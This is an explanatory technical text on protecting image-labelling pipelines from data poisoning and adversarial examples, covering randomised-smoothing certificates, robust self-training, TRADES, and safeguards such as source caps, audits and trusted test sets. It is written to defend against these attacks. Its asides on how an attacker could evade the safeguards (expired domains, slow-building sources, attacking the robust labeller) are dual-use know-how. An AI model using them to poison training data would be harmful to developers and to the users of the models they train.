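Tests can only report the attacks that somebody has tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a given size can alter the label. Randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved an exact guarantee in 2019, works with any classifier. The labeller classifies many copies of a picture, each with different Gaussian noise, and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label has a probability of at least $p$, where $p$ is above one half, no change shorter than

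$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can make another label win. Distances are Euclidean, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

The formula is easiest to see for a flat boundary at distance $d$ from the picture. The picture with noise added stays on the correct side with probability $p = \Phi(d/\sigma)$, so $d = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Cohen and colleagues proved that a flat boundary is the worst case, so with a boundary of any other shape and the same $p$, an attacker has to move the picture at least as far.

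With noise of 0.25 and a winning probability of 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. On a CIFAR-10 picture, changing every value by about 1.5 grey levels would reach that radius. The benchmark allows changes of up to 8 grey levels, which can produce a length of 1.74, far outside the certificate.

The radius grows slowly as the number of noisy copies increases. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.62. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is 0.95. Stronger noise would extend the radius but hide more of the object. Huang and colleagues note that certified defences often take a lot of computation to run or resist actual attacks less well than adversarially trained models. A pipeline that labels millions of pictures would need that extra computation for every one.

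A labelling pipeline receives only the picture that the attacker posted, not the original. If the attacker moved the picture further than $R$, the labeller can return the wrong label with a valid certificate, because the certificate guarantees only that nearby pictures get the same label, not that the label is correct. The certificate also doesn't cover large local changes, such as stickers, or mistakes that the labeller learned from its own training data. Captions are even harder to certify, because free text has no most common label unless the developer first sorts it into classes.

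### When unlabelled data make a model more robust

In 2019, Carmon and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues each used machine-made labels to improve robustness. In a method called robust self-training, Carmon's group trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, had it label 500,000 more images, and then used adversarial training on the hand-labelled and machine-labelled images together. RobustBench lists the resulting model at 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack when each pixel value can change by up to 8 grey levels.

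Unlabelled pictures help because part of robustness has nothing to do with the correct label. A widely used loss for adversarial training, called TRADES, separates the two parts:

$$J\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\big(f(x),\, f(x+r)\big)$$

The term $D$ measures how much the network's output changes when someone alters the picture, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Because $D$ doesn't contain the label $y$, training on a picture with a wrong pseudo-label can still make the network's output more stable under such changes.

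These results are compatible with Carlini's experiments, in which poisoning 0.1% of the unlabelled data was often enough to change a chosen prediction. Carmon's and Uesato's groups assumed that no attacker had supplied any of the unlabelled images, so the wrong pseudo-labels were the labeller's ordinary mistakes, whereas Carlini's attacker designed images to spread one wrong label. Unlabelled data can make a network more robust on average even if a few of the images cause an error that an attacker chose.

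Robust training doesn't correct such an error. If a statue has a captured pseudo-label of "cat", the first term trains the network to answer "cat", and the second trains it to keep that wrong answer for every picture within epsilon.

Recent work avoids much of this risk by using generated images instead of scraped ones. Bartoldson's best network trained on 300 million generated images, and Huang's best CIFAR-10 model trained on 50 million from a generator trained only on CIFAR-10. Outsiders can't upload images to these datasets, but an attacker who had poisoned the generator could still influence the images it produces.

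### Safeguards around the labeller

Developers can also change how they collect and check data. Researchers have tested these measures much less than defences inside the model, and several of the measures are supported only by reasoning.

| Measure | Evidence | Main cost | Attacker it would not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording where each picture came from | Reasoned advice | Storage, and discarding pictures that have changed | One who posts from many unconnected sites |
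| Limiting each source's share of a label | Reasoned advice | Losing honest pictures from specialist sites | One who controls many sources |
| Using labellers with different weaknesses | Transfer tests | Extra computing and discarded pictures | One who fools all of them at once |
| Auditing rare labels and new sources more heavily | Reasoned advice, supported by sampling arithmetic | Reviewers' time | One who uses a common label and an old source |
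| Withholding trusted test data | Small trials | Careful hand-labelling, repeated as the collection changes | One who targets a group missing from the test |

If the developer records the source of each picture, a reviewer who finds one ambulance labelled "minibus" can check everything else from the same site, and might find hundreds more. If the record also includes a digital fingerprint of each picture, the developer can detect whether someone has replaced a picture on an expired domain. But many pictures in LAION-400M have changed since its release, mostly for apparently harmless reasons, so rejecting every picture that doesn't match its fingerprint could remove more than two fifths of the collection.

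A limit on the number of pictures from each source has to apply to each label separately. In the invented example, the attacker's 800 mislabelled pictures made up 0.08% of the collection, so a limit of 1% of the whole would not have affected them. A limit of 20 pictures per label from any one source would force the attacker to use at least 40 sources. Expired domains are cheap, so this would inconvenience the attacker more than stop them, but it would also give auditors at least 40 sources to notice.

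An adversarially trained model is a promising second labeller because it relies less on brittle patterns. In the MNIST tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, examples made for the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, while examples made for the trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. An attacker would therefore do better to start from the robust model, or to attack both together. Requiring the two models to agree would also reject many good pictures. The best ImageNet accuracies are 91.0% for ordinary models and 78.8% for robust ones, so the robust model would be wrong on at least 12% of the pictures that the ordinary one labelled correctly. A developer could send rejected pictures of rare objects to reviewers and discard the rest.

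The benefit of weighted audits is the easiest to calculate. Ten checks per label would probably have exposed the planted ambulances. Extra checks on new sources would help against an attacker who has just bought a domain, but would do little against one who posts harmless pictures for a year first. When a network trains on its own guesses, reviewers can get another list of suspicious pictures by monitoring its predictions during training, as Carlini did.

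In *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks*, Lin, Luley and Xiong (2021) kept a labelled set secret and measured the model's accuracy on it after each round of new labels. If accuracy fell by more than a set amount, three other people relabelled the new images, and the system discarded any image on which they disagreed. With one malicious labeller among eleven, the method reached 89% accuracy, compared with about 50% for an ordinary method.

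The trial is weak evidence that the secret test set works on its own, because the method also chose its images differently and added adversarial examples to the training data. The trial had only two classes, aeroplanes and frogs, so mislabelling one class was bound to show in overall accuracy, but it might not with 500 classes. The relabelling rule is also wasteful. If people label CIFAR-10 images correctly 93.91% of the time, as the paper assumes, and err independently, three people will fail to agree on about 17% of legitimate images.

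Chuang, Huang and Li (2025), in *DINA*, show how much a trusted test can reveal. They worked with nearly 400,000 chat messages from a gaming company, where some annotators had given wrong labels because they feared for their jobs. Two experts labelled 1,000 separate messages for testing. The group then combined methods for learning from unreliable labels with adversarial training:

| Test messages | Ordinary model | Combined defence |
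|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 83.5% | 90.3% |
| Words replaced at random | 80.2% | 90.1% |
| Words replaced to mislead the model | 79.8% | 86.2% |

The combined defence was more accurate than the ordinary model throughout, but the deliberate attack lowered its accuracy by 4.1 points, compared with 3.7 for the ordinary model. Its advantage under that attack therefore seems to come from learning the task better despite the bad labels, not from greater resistance to the attack. Nobody could have distinguished these two explanations without the experts' 1,000 labels.
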